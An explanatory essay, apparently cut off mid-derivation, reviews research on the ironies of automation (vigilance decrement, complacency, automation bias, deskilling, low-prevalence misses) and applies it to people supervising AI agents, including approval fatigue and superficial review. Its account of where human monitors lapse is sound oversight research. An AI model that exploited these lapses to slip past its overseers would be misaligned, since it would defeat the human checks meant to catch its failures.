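# The ironies of automation: why people watch reliable machines less closely, and what this means for human oversight of AI

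## What are the ironies of automation?

The ironies of automation are problems that appear when a machine takes over a task and a person stays on to watch it. For example, an operator in a chemical plant used to open and close the valves by hand. Now a computer does it, and the operator watches the displays. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, call this job supervisory control. The machine runs the process, while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the new job can be harder than the old one, and that doing it makes people worse at it.

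Bainbridge's argument now matters for AI too, because human oversight has become a standard safeguard, required by laws such as the EU's AI Act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her reasoning to people who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands or editing files. The reasoning comes from control rooms and cockpits, where it is easiest to follow.

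A Boeing 747-SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco was on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 miles from its destination, when one of its four engines lost power. The uneven thrust pushed the nose towards the dead engine. The autopilot steered increasingly hard against this until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disconnected. The plane went into a steep spiralling dive. The pilots did not understand what was happening, and they recovered only because the forces of the dive dragged the landing gear down, which slowed the aircraft. Barry Strauch (2017) reports in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that the investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring his instruments and thought he would probably have avoided the accident by flying manually as soon as the engine failed.

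Bainbridge's paper describes how automatic control can hide a growing fault by correcting for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control.

### What the designer leaves to the operator

The paper came out four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in the United States. Investigators had partly blamed operator errors, and according to Strauch, managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for operators to be removed from such systems altogether. Bainbridge explained why this would backfire. She defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

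A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and inefficient may try to eliminate the operator. Bainbridge's first objection is that designers make mistakes too, which can be a major source of operating problems. She admits that the data are poor, since the people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) gives a later example. Boeing insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s to the 737 MAX needed no extra training. Neither the pilots nor their airlines knew about software that could force the nose down, and two fatal crashes followed.

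The rest of the paper follows from the other objection, which is that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave everything else to the operator. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could think how to automate. That is no reason to expect a person to do them well, and often nobody has given much thought to helping the operator with them.

Hollnagel and Dekker go further, arguing that the variability of human performance, which engineers usually treat as a source of error, keeps most systems running because people fill the gaps between the design and the actual conditions of work. Bainbridge's argument rests on the weaker premise that automation occasionally fails in ways its designers did not foresee.

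### Taking over

After automation, the operator's remaining jobs are to monitor the automatic system and, if it malfunctions, to take over or call someone more experienced who can. Bainbridge thinks taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the process works, and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.

Bainbridge cites studies of manual skill in process operators changing a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made very few adjustments, and the output moved quickly and smoothly to the new level. Inexperienced operators overshot, corrected, and overshot again. She says that physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how large a correction to make and when. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced one. Losing a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over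 the task is called deskilling.

A skilled controller knows how the process will respond and can act without waiting for feedback. One who is out of practice has to wait, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction a moment ago. Counteracting clumsy corrections also adds work. All this happens after something has already gone wrong, when the operator needs more skill than usual and less to do.

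Knowledge also fades without use. People recall more easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching can replace this, because facts learned without practice aren't connected to any experience. She also worries that the automated plants of 1983 relied on skills the next generation of operators would never acquire, since most of the people monitoring them had once run the same plants by hand.

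The third requirement, which people outside the field tend to overlook, is what Bainbridge calls working storage. This is the running set of predictions and decisions that someone controlling a process keeps in mind, such as what the process is about to do and what to try next. It takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over from a machine doesn't have that time and has to act on minimal information.

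Later researchers describe what is missing as situation awareness, or knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people take over slowly or poorly when a system fails if they were not actively controlling it beforehand.

A cruise-ship accident that Strauch described went much as Bainbridge had predicted. The captain and his deputy set the ship's navigation system for a sea state that did not match the actual conditions. When the ship began to wander, they raised its steering limit to silence the alarms. Then they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. As the turns grew, the mate disconnected the system and steered by hand, as operators learn to do when automation behaves strangely. His corrections made the swings larger, the ship heeled over to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people aboard suffered injuries.

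The mate plainly knew nothing about the settings, but nothing in Strauch's account shows that he had ever steered better. The case is therefore good evidence for the point about the current picture but weak evidence for deskilling. Strauch also chose his accidents because they fit the paper, so they illustrate its argument without testing it.

### Monitoring

Bainbridge's argument that monitoring is hard begins with research from the Second World War. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double steps. After half an hour, they detected about 10 percent fewer of these steps, and detections kept falling, but more slowly, for the rest of the two-hour watch. This decline in how well people detect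 rare signals the longer they watch is called the vigilance decrement.

From this Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, and that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". She was right about motivation, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) note in *The vigilance decrement* that urging Mackworth's subjects to be especially attentive did nothing, whereas a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decrement. But "impossible" overstates the result, because a drop of a tenth, though serious for someone hunting submarines, is still far from missing everything.

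Researchers also disagree about what declines. Klein and Feltmate describe a dispute, running since the 1960s, over whether tired watchers lose the ability to tell a signal from the background or still notice it but want to be surer before they report it. A third possibility is that they have stopped looking because they are daydreaming or half asleep. This possibility is hard to distinguish from the others in the data, because a person who isn't looking makes no reports, right or wrong.

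If people can't watch for rare faults, an alarm has to do it, but the same operator must then notice when the alarm fails. Some managers try to force attention by making the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents: a user may go on prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue when it comes from the sheer number of requests.

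In the middle of this passage is a sentence that has mattered more than its length suggests. Bainbridge says that after a long stretch in which the automatics have worked well enough, their operator no longer keeps an effective watch on them. This is a different claim from the one about half an hour. Mackworth's subjects had no machine to trust; they got worse simply because time passed. Bainbridge is now saying that a good track record makes people check less. The usual name for this is automation complacency, meaning that someone monitors an automated system less than some standard requires and so misses its failures or notices them late. (What the standard ought to be is a real question, since checking a machine that almost never fails has costs too.)

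Bainbridge calls the next irony more serious. The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. This is hard in a batch process, where temperature or pressure must follow a set path over time, because the operator has to know the right path at every moment, which takes special training or displays. The deeper difficulty is that a computer applying fully specified rules works faster than a person, weighs more variables and uses more precise criteria, so nobody can check it in real time. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company used the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no obvious basis for judging, and Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

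Again the word seems too strong, because people can often recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one. An operator who could never calculate the best valve settings can still see that a tank is overflowing. The argument is strongest for silent failures, which produce no alarm, failed test or other visible sign, because the only way to catch them is to redo the reasoning.

### The last irony

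Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She takes this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it. A skilled operator knows he can take over if he has to. Without that skill, the job is boring but very responsible, and the operator has no chance to acquire the abilities he needs to handle the responsibility.

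Bainbridge therefore suggests, as her last irony, that the most successful automated systems, the ones that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it as part of their normal work. If the automation almost never needs help, operators don't get that experience, and someone has to supply the practice artificially. She also points out that training is limited because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Her remedies include simulator practice, short spells of manual control and better alarms.

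Bainbridge's argument applies only to some processes, a limit that later retellings tend to drop. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, she says, it should shut down automatically. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, no person could respond in time, so the response must be automatic whatever it costs. If an automatic response isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the plant. That leaves processes that someone has to keep going through a failure and that allow enough time for a person to make a difference, with an aircraft in flight as the standard example.

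### What Bainbridge had to go on

In the paper, Bainbridge reasoned from laboratory psychology, studies of process operators (including her own), and plants she knew. She reported no new experiment. Data supported the contrast between experienced and inexperienced controllers and the decline of attention over time, but she cited nothing for the claims that unused skills fade and that operators stop checking automatic systems that have been working well.

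Both ideas were already being discussed. Three years earlier, Wiener and Curry (1980) had written in *Flight-Deck Automation* that papers on the subject almost had to open by saying that the human operator was becoming a monitor, and was not very good at it. They quote a letter from a flight training manager about good first officers who had spent only eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. When these pilots returned to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, they showed what the manager called "inactivity or complacency", and the airline doubled part of their training time. But Wiener and Curry note that no accident investigation had yet cited a loss of flying proficiency as a contributing factor.

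They were more cautious than Bainbridge about what was known. They pointed out that laboratory work on vigilance dealt mostly with perception, such as noticing a light, whereas a pilot has to think. For example, an aircraft 100 miles from its destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour, needs 50 gallons to get there. If the tanks hold only 40, no single instrument shows a fault. They left open whether this sort of monitoring also gets worse with time, how fast skills fade, and whether a monitor detects failures better or worse than someone in active control. On the last question, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel had found that monitors did worse, in an experiment that Strauch mentions.

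The two papers disagree about how reliability affects the problem. Wiener and Curry guessed that equipment of intermediate reliability would be the most insidious, because it would seem highly reliable but still fail often enough that detecting failures mattered. They thought operators of very reliable equipment would have little need to detect failures. Bainbridge thought the problem kept getting worse as reliability increased. Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Bainbridge asks how well the operator copes once a failure has happened, while Wiener and Curry also consider how often failures happen. Both could be right, and any conclusion about AI depends greatly on which question someone has in mind.

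### Five problems that are easy to confuse

The common term "automation bias" does not appear in Bainbridge's paper. It means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Wiener and Curry describe a DC-9 at Denver whose stall warning went off falsely at about 150 knots during takeoff, although the airspeed and nose angle looked normal. The crew abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway. Wiener and Curry add that the pilots probably had little choice but to believe the warning, which is a reason to be careful with the word "bias" when the only evidence is a bad outcome.

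| Problem | What brings it on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching, even with no machine to trust | A radar operator misses a submarine late in the watch |
| Automation complacency | A long run of good performance by the machine | A plant operator logs readings without taking them in |
| Automation bias | A wrong alert or recommendation, or the lack of a warning | A crew abandons a takeoff because of a false stall warning |
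| Out-of-the-loop problem | Not having been in control just before the failure | A ship's mate takes the helm without knowing the settings |
| Deskilling | Months or years without practice | A pilot flies less well by hand after a long spell on an automated aircraft |

In real accidents, complacency is hard to separate from other causes. In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. The crew put the plane on autopilot at 2,000 feet and became absorbed in the problem with the light. The autopilot disengaged without their noticing, and the plane sank in a slow spiral. An altitude chime sounded, and a radar operator who had seen the descent asked them an ambiguous question, but they flew into the ground. The crew had left the flying to the autopilot and stopped checking it, which could be called complacency, but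 they were also busy with the light. We can't tell from the record whether a crew that trusted the autopilot less would have looked up.

### Reliability and capability

Bainbridge writes about "advanced" and "successful" automation without distinguishing reliability from capability. Reliability is the share of cases in which a system does its task correctly. Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do. A thermostat is very reliable but can do only one simple task. A new AI system may attempt work that its predecessor could not do, and make mistakes on it more often than its predecessor did on easier work.

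Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how much accuracy and reliability can differ. They define "reliability" more broadly, to include whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes in its instructions or surroundings, and can tell when it is likely to fail. One of their measures gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its user knows what to expect. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability in this broad sense improved only a little. It improved moderately on simulated customer-service work and hardly at all on more open-ended assistant tasks.

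Those models did become more reliable in the narrow sense that they got a larger share of the test's tasks right. They lagged mostly in consistency and in the ability to distinguish their successes from their failures. This matters to an overseer because a person can watch the places where a system is known to fail, but has nowhere in particular to look if its failures are scattered.

The parts of Bainbridge's argument depend on different properties of the machine. Complacency follows from reliability, because people stop checking a machine with a good track record. The "impossible task" follows from capability, because the machine outperforms whoever is checking it. Deskilling depends mainly on the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to deciding and acting. Mitchell and colleagues restate the irony in terms of capability, so that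 the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to intervene. That is a fair reading of the passages on skill, but it fits the passage on complacency less well, because an agent that takes on very hard work and often fails visibly gives its overseer good reason to keep watching.

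## Do people catch fewer failures when automation is more reliable?

People probably do catch fewer failures when automation is more reliable, at least when they have other work to do, but the best-known experiment on the question doesn't show it. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people missed most of a machine's failures when its reliability never changed. People did about equally badly whether the machine dealt with 87.5% of faults or 56.25%. The evidence that higher reliability makes monitoring worse comes mainly from other studies, and a fairly large 2019 study found almost no effect.

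### The three-task experiment

In the late 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration was planning computer aids that would alert air traffic controllers to upcoming problems and suggest solutions. Controllers who relied on an aid might become worse at noticing what it missed. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tested this in *A comparison of detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task*. People watched a simulated radar display for two hours, with or without an aid that announced conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed once early in the session and once late. People who had been using it were somewhat slower to respond to the early failure, but otherwise did about as well as people who had never had it.

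These people only had to watch for conflicts, whereas a pilot watches the automation while doing several other things, so Parasuraman's group gave people more to do. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment, in which 24 adults did three tasks on one screen in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at the right level, and watched four gauges for pointers that drifted out of range. A computer did most of the gauge-watching for them.

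Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes. Normally the computer detected a fault, lit a red warning light and fixed the problem within four seconds. When the computer failed, a green "OK" light stayed on and the drifting pointer was the only sign of the fault. The person had ten seconds to press the right key. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer wasn't completely reliable and that they were responsible for any faults it missed.

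For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5%) for six of them, and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other six. For the remaining participants, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Parasuraman and colleagues expected constant reliability to cause more complacency. They took this idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people often settle on a view of something when they first meet it and stop revising that view if the thing keeps behaving the same way.

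People using a machine with constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, while those using one with variable reliability caught 82%. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every block after that. The experimenters switched off the computer's fault detection for the last twenty minutes. People in the constant-reliability group then improved but never caught up with the others.

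In the study by Parasuraman and colleagues, both groups had been good at spotting faults when they did the whole job by hand, so a lack of skill doesn't explain why one group later caught fewer. The people whose automation varied in reliability did no worse at the joystick and fuel tasks, so they weren't catching more failures by neglecting their other work.

But the difference between the two constant machines was not significant, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that reliability breeds complacency. Complacency is also hard to attribute to a good track record when one of the computers missed seven faults every ten minutes. The experiment does support the claim that people stop checking a machine that always performs the same way, even if it performs rather badly.

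However, only six people used each constant machine, so the experiment could easily have missed a fairly large effect of reliability. The nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence for or against an effect.

The number of faults that both the computer and the person missed is separate from the share of failures the person caught. The table gives rough figures for a ten-minute block, assuming people caught a third of the failures with either constant machine.

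| Computer's reliability | Faults the computer missed | Share the person caught | Faults that both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% | 2 | 33% | 1.3 |
| Constant, 56.25% | 7 | 33% | 4.7 |
| Alternating, 72% on average | 4.5 | 82% | 0.8 |

Among the constant machines, the more reliable one clearly gave the better overall result, because the person had fewer failures to miss. The alternating machine gave the best overall result of all, even though it was much less reliable than the 87.5% machine, because the person watching it caught more failures.

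Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, added a follow-up experiment in which watching the gauges was the only task, bringing the total to 40 people. People caught nearly all the failures, regardless of how reliable the computer was. This fits Thackray and Touchstone's result and suggests that this kind of complacency depends on having something else to do.

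### Attempts to find an effect of reliability

May and colleagues (1993), from the same group, varied reliability and found that the less reliable the automation was, the more of its failures people caught. The original experiment had not found this. Even with the least reliable automation, people caught fewer failures than those who watched the gauges without automation. So some of the harm seems to come from using automation at all, however reliable it is.

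Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, repeated the three-task experiment as closely as they could, again with 24 people, including six on each constant-reliability machine. They added an eye tracker and questions about trust. People whose machine stayed at 87.5% reliability caught the smallest share of failures. Those whose machine stayed at 56.25% did about as well as people whose machine's reliability kept changing.

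People did catch fewer failures when the machine was more reliable, but this result replicates only half of the original. In 1993, people missed most failures even with a consistently unreliable machine, which didn't happen in 2004. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed from the original, since they hadn't been able to find every detail of it. With groups of six, the difference could also be due to chance.

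Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, used reliability levels closer to those of real equipment. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Monitoring got worse as reliability went up and as people gained experience with the system. People also missed more failures on displays that were harder to interpret, and this effect was large. Bailey (2004), *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, which seems to describe the same two studies, adds that people who said they trusted automation more and used it more often were worse monitors overall.

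Reliability may reduce checking by raising trust, but the evidence is mixed. Bailey and Scerbo found that trust rose with reliability while monitoring fell. In the Toronto experiment, people who trusted their machine more caught fewer failures (a correlation of −0.39), so trust seems to matter. But people trusted the 87.5% reliable machine no more than the 56.25% one, so trust didn't explain why the group with the reliable machine did worst. The test for a difference in trust was weak, though, with only about a 30% chance of detecting one.

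The main evidence against an effect of reliability comes from *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (Foroughi and colleagues, 2019). In this study, 96 people watched several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They caught roughly the same share of failures at each level, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the displays. They did worse when the workload was high, which is consistent with the three-task experiments.

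This study was much larger than the Toronto one but addressed a somewhat different question. Each person watched good and bad machines side by side, and may have formed one impression of the whole set instead of learning which display needed the most attention. That is evidence that people don't finely adjust their attention to each machine's record. It is weaker evidence on whether people who have only used a very good machine watch it less closely than people who have only used a poor one.

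Foroughi and colleagues also found that people overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. People's attention is drawn to a false alarm, but they have to look for a miss themselves.

Together, these studies make it likely that people catch fewer failures with more reliable automation when they have competing tasks and each person works with only one level of reliability. It is still very unclear how sharply detection falls as reliability rises.

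### One failure after a good run

In most of these experiments the automation failed every few minutes, a rate no airline would accept. Some researchers have therefore run experiments in which the automation works perfectly until it fails once.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) put a single failure into a half-hour session. When people had other tasks to do, they were more likely to miss the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Bailey and Scerbo also tested people on a single failure, over three sessions, and concluded that a highly reliable system and long experience with it could severely impair people's ability to notice something they didn't expect.

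De Waard and colleagues (1999) tested drivers in a simulator of an automated highway, where the car controlled its own speed and followed the vehicle in front. When the system failed to respond properly in an emergency, the driver needed to brake, and only about half did so effectively. Some of the others may have noticed the danger but reacted too slowly, or assumed that the car was about to brake, so the result doesn't tell us exactly how many were watching. It does show that drivers don't always brake effectively when automation fails, even if the hazard is visible straight ahead.

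Wickens and colleagues (2015) asked whether it matters how the machine fails the first time. People ran a simulated process plant and had to diagnose its faults, with help from a decision aid that gave correct advice on several trials in a row. Then, without warning, the aid gave either no advice or wrong advice. People who got no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, while those who got wrong advice were much less accurate because many followed it.

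The classic experiments on automation bias also found large effects. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, and gave some of them a computer aid that flagged events they needed to respond to. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. When it displayed an instruction that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right.

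Professional pilots did no better in an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1998). They missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to handle or report. All the pilots who received a false engine fire message eventually shut the engine down, although the other indicators were normal. But an engine fire is an emergency, and a pilot in a simulator loses little by being too cautious.

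Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They also concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

The experiments on automation bias described here show that people rely heavily on a good aid and do badly when it fails. People would plausibly rely even more heavily on a better aid, but that is an inference, because none of these experiments compared a more reliable aid with a less reliable one.

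### Why people miss the failures

The three main explanations for missed failures are that people may be attending to other tasks, may have been watching for too long, or may be bad at finding things that rarely occur. All three could be true at once, but they have different implications. An overseer with nothing else to do should be fine if the problem is competing work, but will still miss a lot if the problem is that failures are rare.

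Parasuraman and Manzey favour an explanation based on competing tasks. On their account, a person with several tasks shifts attention from the one a machine is handling to those that need constant input, which may be sensible. If nothing bad happens, the person learns that checking less is safe and checks even less. Noticing a failure makes them check more for a while. Parasuraman and Manzey treat automation bias as a related effect, in which a person gives too little attention to information that would contradict the machine.

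The best evidence for this is that Parasuraman's participants caught nearly every failure when they had only the gauges to watch. Eye tracking also supports it. In the Toronto experiment, people with the constant 87.5% machine went longer between looks at the gauges than anyone else, and across the experiment, longer gaps went with fewer detections (a correlation of −0.57). Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that air traffic controllers who missed a conflict when their conflict-detection aid failed had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it.

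Automation can also direct attention to the wrong place. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined two aids in a simulated air traffic control task, one that highlights aircraft that might be in conflict and another that automates more of the job. If the second aid failed but the highlighting still worked, having both could help. If the highlighting failed as well, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they were relying on the highlighting to know where to look.

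But people can look at a gauge without paying attention to it. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges to the middle of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing them, and people still missed failures of a machine whose reliability stayed constant. In the Toronto eye-tracking data, the time between looks grew for the first half hour and then shrank, until people with the 87.5% machine were looking at the gauges almost as often as everyone else. Their detection of failures didn't recover to match. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as a reason to doubt that complacency was the right name for the problem, since a complacent person should look less and less.

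They suggest that low confidence may have led people to look at the gauges again. The participants knew that the machine sometimes failed, but they saw few failures and nobody told them when they had missed one, so they may have started to worry.

The vigilance decrement that Mackworth found with his clock test can't be the main reason for the results of the three-task experiment. People whose machines had constant reliability watched for as long as people whose machines had variable reliability, but only the constant-reliability group did badly. People who had only the gauges to watch had no serious difficulty either, although their task was more like Mackworth's.

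One likely reason is that the gauges were easier to monitor. A double step of Mackworth's pointer was over almost at once, so anyone whose attention lapsed at that moment missed it, while a faulty gauge stayed out of range for ten seconds. The vigilance decrement should therefore matter most when machines fail briefly or subtly.

In Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment, people did worse when the failure came later in the session. This could be a vigilance decrement, but a later failure follows both a longer period of watching and a longer run of perfect performance by the machine. Someone who misses it might be tired or might have learned to trust the machine, and we can't tell which from the timing of the failure.

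People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rarely there, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for a tool in cluttered images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They had no automated help, so reliance on automation can't explain the extra misses.

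People who rarely find anything seem to give up on each image sooner and to want stronger evidence before they say that a target is there. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) proposed a less worrying explanation, that people who answer "no" a hundred times in a row may press the key too quickly and notice the target a moment later. In their experiment, most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But Wolfe and colleagues (2007) allowed corrections in a harder search that resembled baggage screening, and the effect remained. So hasty key presses explain some of the extra misses, mainly in easy searches.

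The effect of reliability is hard to separate from the effect of rarity, because a more reliable machine leaves fewer failures to find. An experimenter can separate the two by changing the total number of faults. For example, a machine that catches 87.5% of 56 faults leaves seven for the person, the same number as a machine that catches 56.25% of 16. The original three-task experiment and the Toronto one both kept the total at 16, so higher reliability always meant fewer failures.

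The two experiments differ on whether people miss failures because failures are rare. In the original, people with the constant 56.25% machine had seven failures to find in each block, more than people with variable machines had on average, and still did much worse, so rarity can't explain the result. In Toronto, people with two failures per block did badly, while those with seven, or with an average of 4.5, did well, as we would expect if rarity were the cause.

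Bagheri and Jamieson argued that low signal rates alone couldn't explain their result. They looked only at the blocks in which the variable machines ran at 87.5% reliability, so that everyone had two failures to find, and people with variable machines still caught more of them. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because those people had just come from ten minutes with seven failures and had good reason to expect failures to be common. That expectation could explain why they caught more.

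So competing tasks probably explain most of the results of the three-task experiments, where failures were common by ordinary standards. The rarity of failures could matter much more in systems that seldom fail, and it would affect even an overseer with no other tasks.

### From failures every few minutes to failures every few years

The "high-reliability" machine in the three-task experiment failed twice every ten minutes, or twelve times an hour. Someone who watched it full time, for about 2,000 hours a year, would face about 24,000 failures a year. Many of the systems that matter most fail once in months or years. The experiment compared failure rates that differed by a factor of 3.5, and applying its results to a machine that fails once a year means extrapolating by a factor of 24,000. If the detection rate falls a little between seven failures per ten minutes and two, we can't tell from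 the data whether it would keep falling almost to zero or level off as failures became rarer.

Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit how well people and machines handle a total breakdown even if the automation had been 99% to 100% reliable. This is a reasonable guess, but their experiment didn't test it.

Single-failure experiments come closer, but each participant provides only one data point, because people are on the alert after the first failure. If 10 out of 20 people catch it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 27% and 73%. An experimenter would need several hundred participants to distinguish a 50% catch rate with one machine from a 40% rate with another.

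A laboratory also can't reproduce years of uneventful work. People who volunteer for an experiment expect something to happen, and researchers often warn them that the machine is imperfect, which should make them more watchful than someone who has done the job for years. But volunteers also have much less at stake than real operators and know less about what a failure looks like. Nobody knows which of these differences is larger, so experiments could overstate or understate how often real operators miss failures.

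Medical screening provides some evidence from real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known results into the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, where fewer than one case in a hundred shows cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers. Rarity therefore affects trained professionals doing a job they know is important, not only students. But the radiologists still found 70% of the cancers in the normal workload, far from the total failure that Bainbridge's word "impossible" suggests.

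Radiologists, however, examine every image and have to give an answer for each one. Someone overseeing a machine that fails once a year usually has no list of cases to check, and may not be looking when it fails. Field data on that situation are scarce because when an overseer misses a silent failure and no harm follows, nobody records it.

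## Is watching less a mistake or a sensible use of attention?

Watching a reliable machine less can be sensible, and someone who does so will miss some of its failures without having done anything wrong. This is a problem for research on complacency, because researchers have often inferred complacency from missed failures. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, quotes an early definition from the coding manual for a US aviation incident reporting system, which includes the phrase "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The assumption has to be unjustified, and a pilot who assumes that a system is working because it worked on the last 10,000 flights has a fairly good justification, even if the system fails on the next flight.

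### Complacent compared with what?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000), and Moray developed it in a 2003 paper. They argued that complacency means looking at something less often than one should, so a researcher must work out how often someone should look before showing that they are complacent. Moray called people who look too rarely complacent, people who look too often sceptical, and people who look about as often as they should "eutectic".

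Missed failures don't prove that an operator watched too little, because even the best possible monitor misses some. Suppose an operator has so many displays that she can check each one only every 20 seconds. If a failure is visible for 10 seconds, she will miss it about half the time. She could check one display more often, but then she would miss more failures on the others.

The objection applies to the 1993 three-task experiment, but the experiment's results suggest an answer. People whose machines varied in reliability caught more failures without doing worse at their other tasks, so people whose machines had constant reliability could apparently have checked the gauges more with little effect on their other work. This comparison gives a rough standard for judging their monitoring without any calculation, although the groups were so small that a modest decline in the other tasks could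 have gone unnoticed.

Bagheri and Jamieson, who repeated the experiment in Toronto, tried to calculate the standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), a chapter of the conference volume *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development*. They assumed that a person can look at one of the three tasks each second, and they gave each task an error score between 0 and 1. The score for the gauges is the share of the computer's failures that the person misses. The scores for the other two tasks are the share of time that the target is outside its box and the share of time that the fuel is at the wrong level. To find out how these scores depend on how often people look, they ran a pilot study in which people looked at one task at a time, at fixed intervals paced by a metronome. They then calculated which division of attention gave the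 lowest total score.

The optimal schedule was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the joystick task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. It was almost the same whether the computer caught 87.5% of faults or 56.25%. People whose computer consistently caught 87.5% looked at the gauges less often than was optimal, while those whose computer varied in reliability did not differ significantly from the optimum.

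Bagheri and Jamieson still doubted that this was complacency, because the first group's looking had recovered by the eighth ten-minute block. But a later recovery does not seem to excuse the earlier neglect. The optimum is only a reference point, since it assumes people look at regular intervals and never glance down at the keyboard.

Reliability makes no difference to Bagheri and Jamieson's answer because they measure the share of failures missed, so missing two failures out of two counts as much as missing seven out of seven. This is fair in an experiment whose participants have been told that the three tasks matter equally, but in most real work seven failures do more harm than two. Bagheri and Jamieson themselves point out that someone who watches the more reliable machine at the same rate will more often look and find nothing, which makes watching less rewarding.

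### When a check is worth making

In real work, a rule for when to check a machine has to take its failures into account. Suppose a program prepares invoices, and a clerk can check each one before it goes out. Let p be the chance that an invoice contains an error, q the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of the check.

If the clerk doesn't check, the expected loss is pL. If the clerk does check, the cost is c, plus p(1 − q)L for errors that the check fails to reveal. Checking is therefore better when

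c + p(1 − q)L < pL,

which simplifies to

pqL > c.

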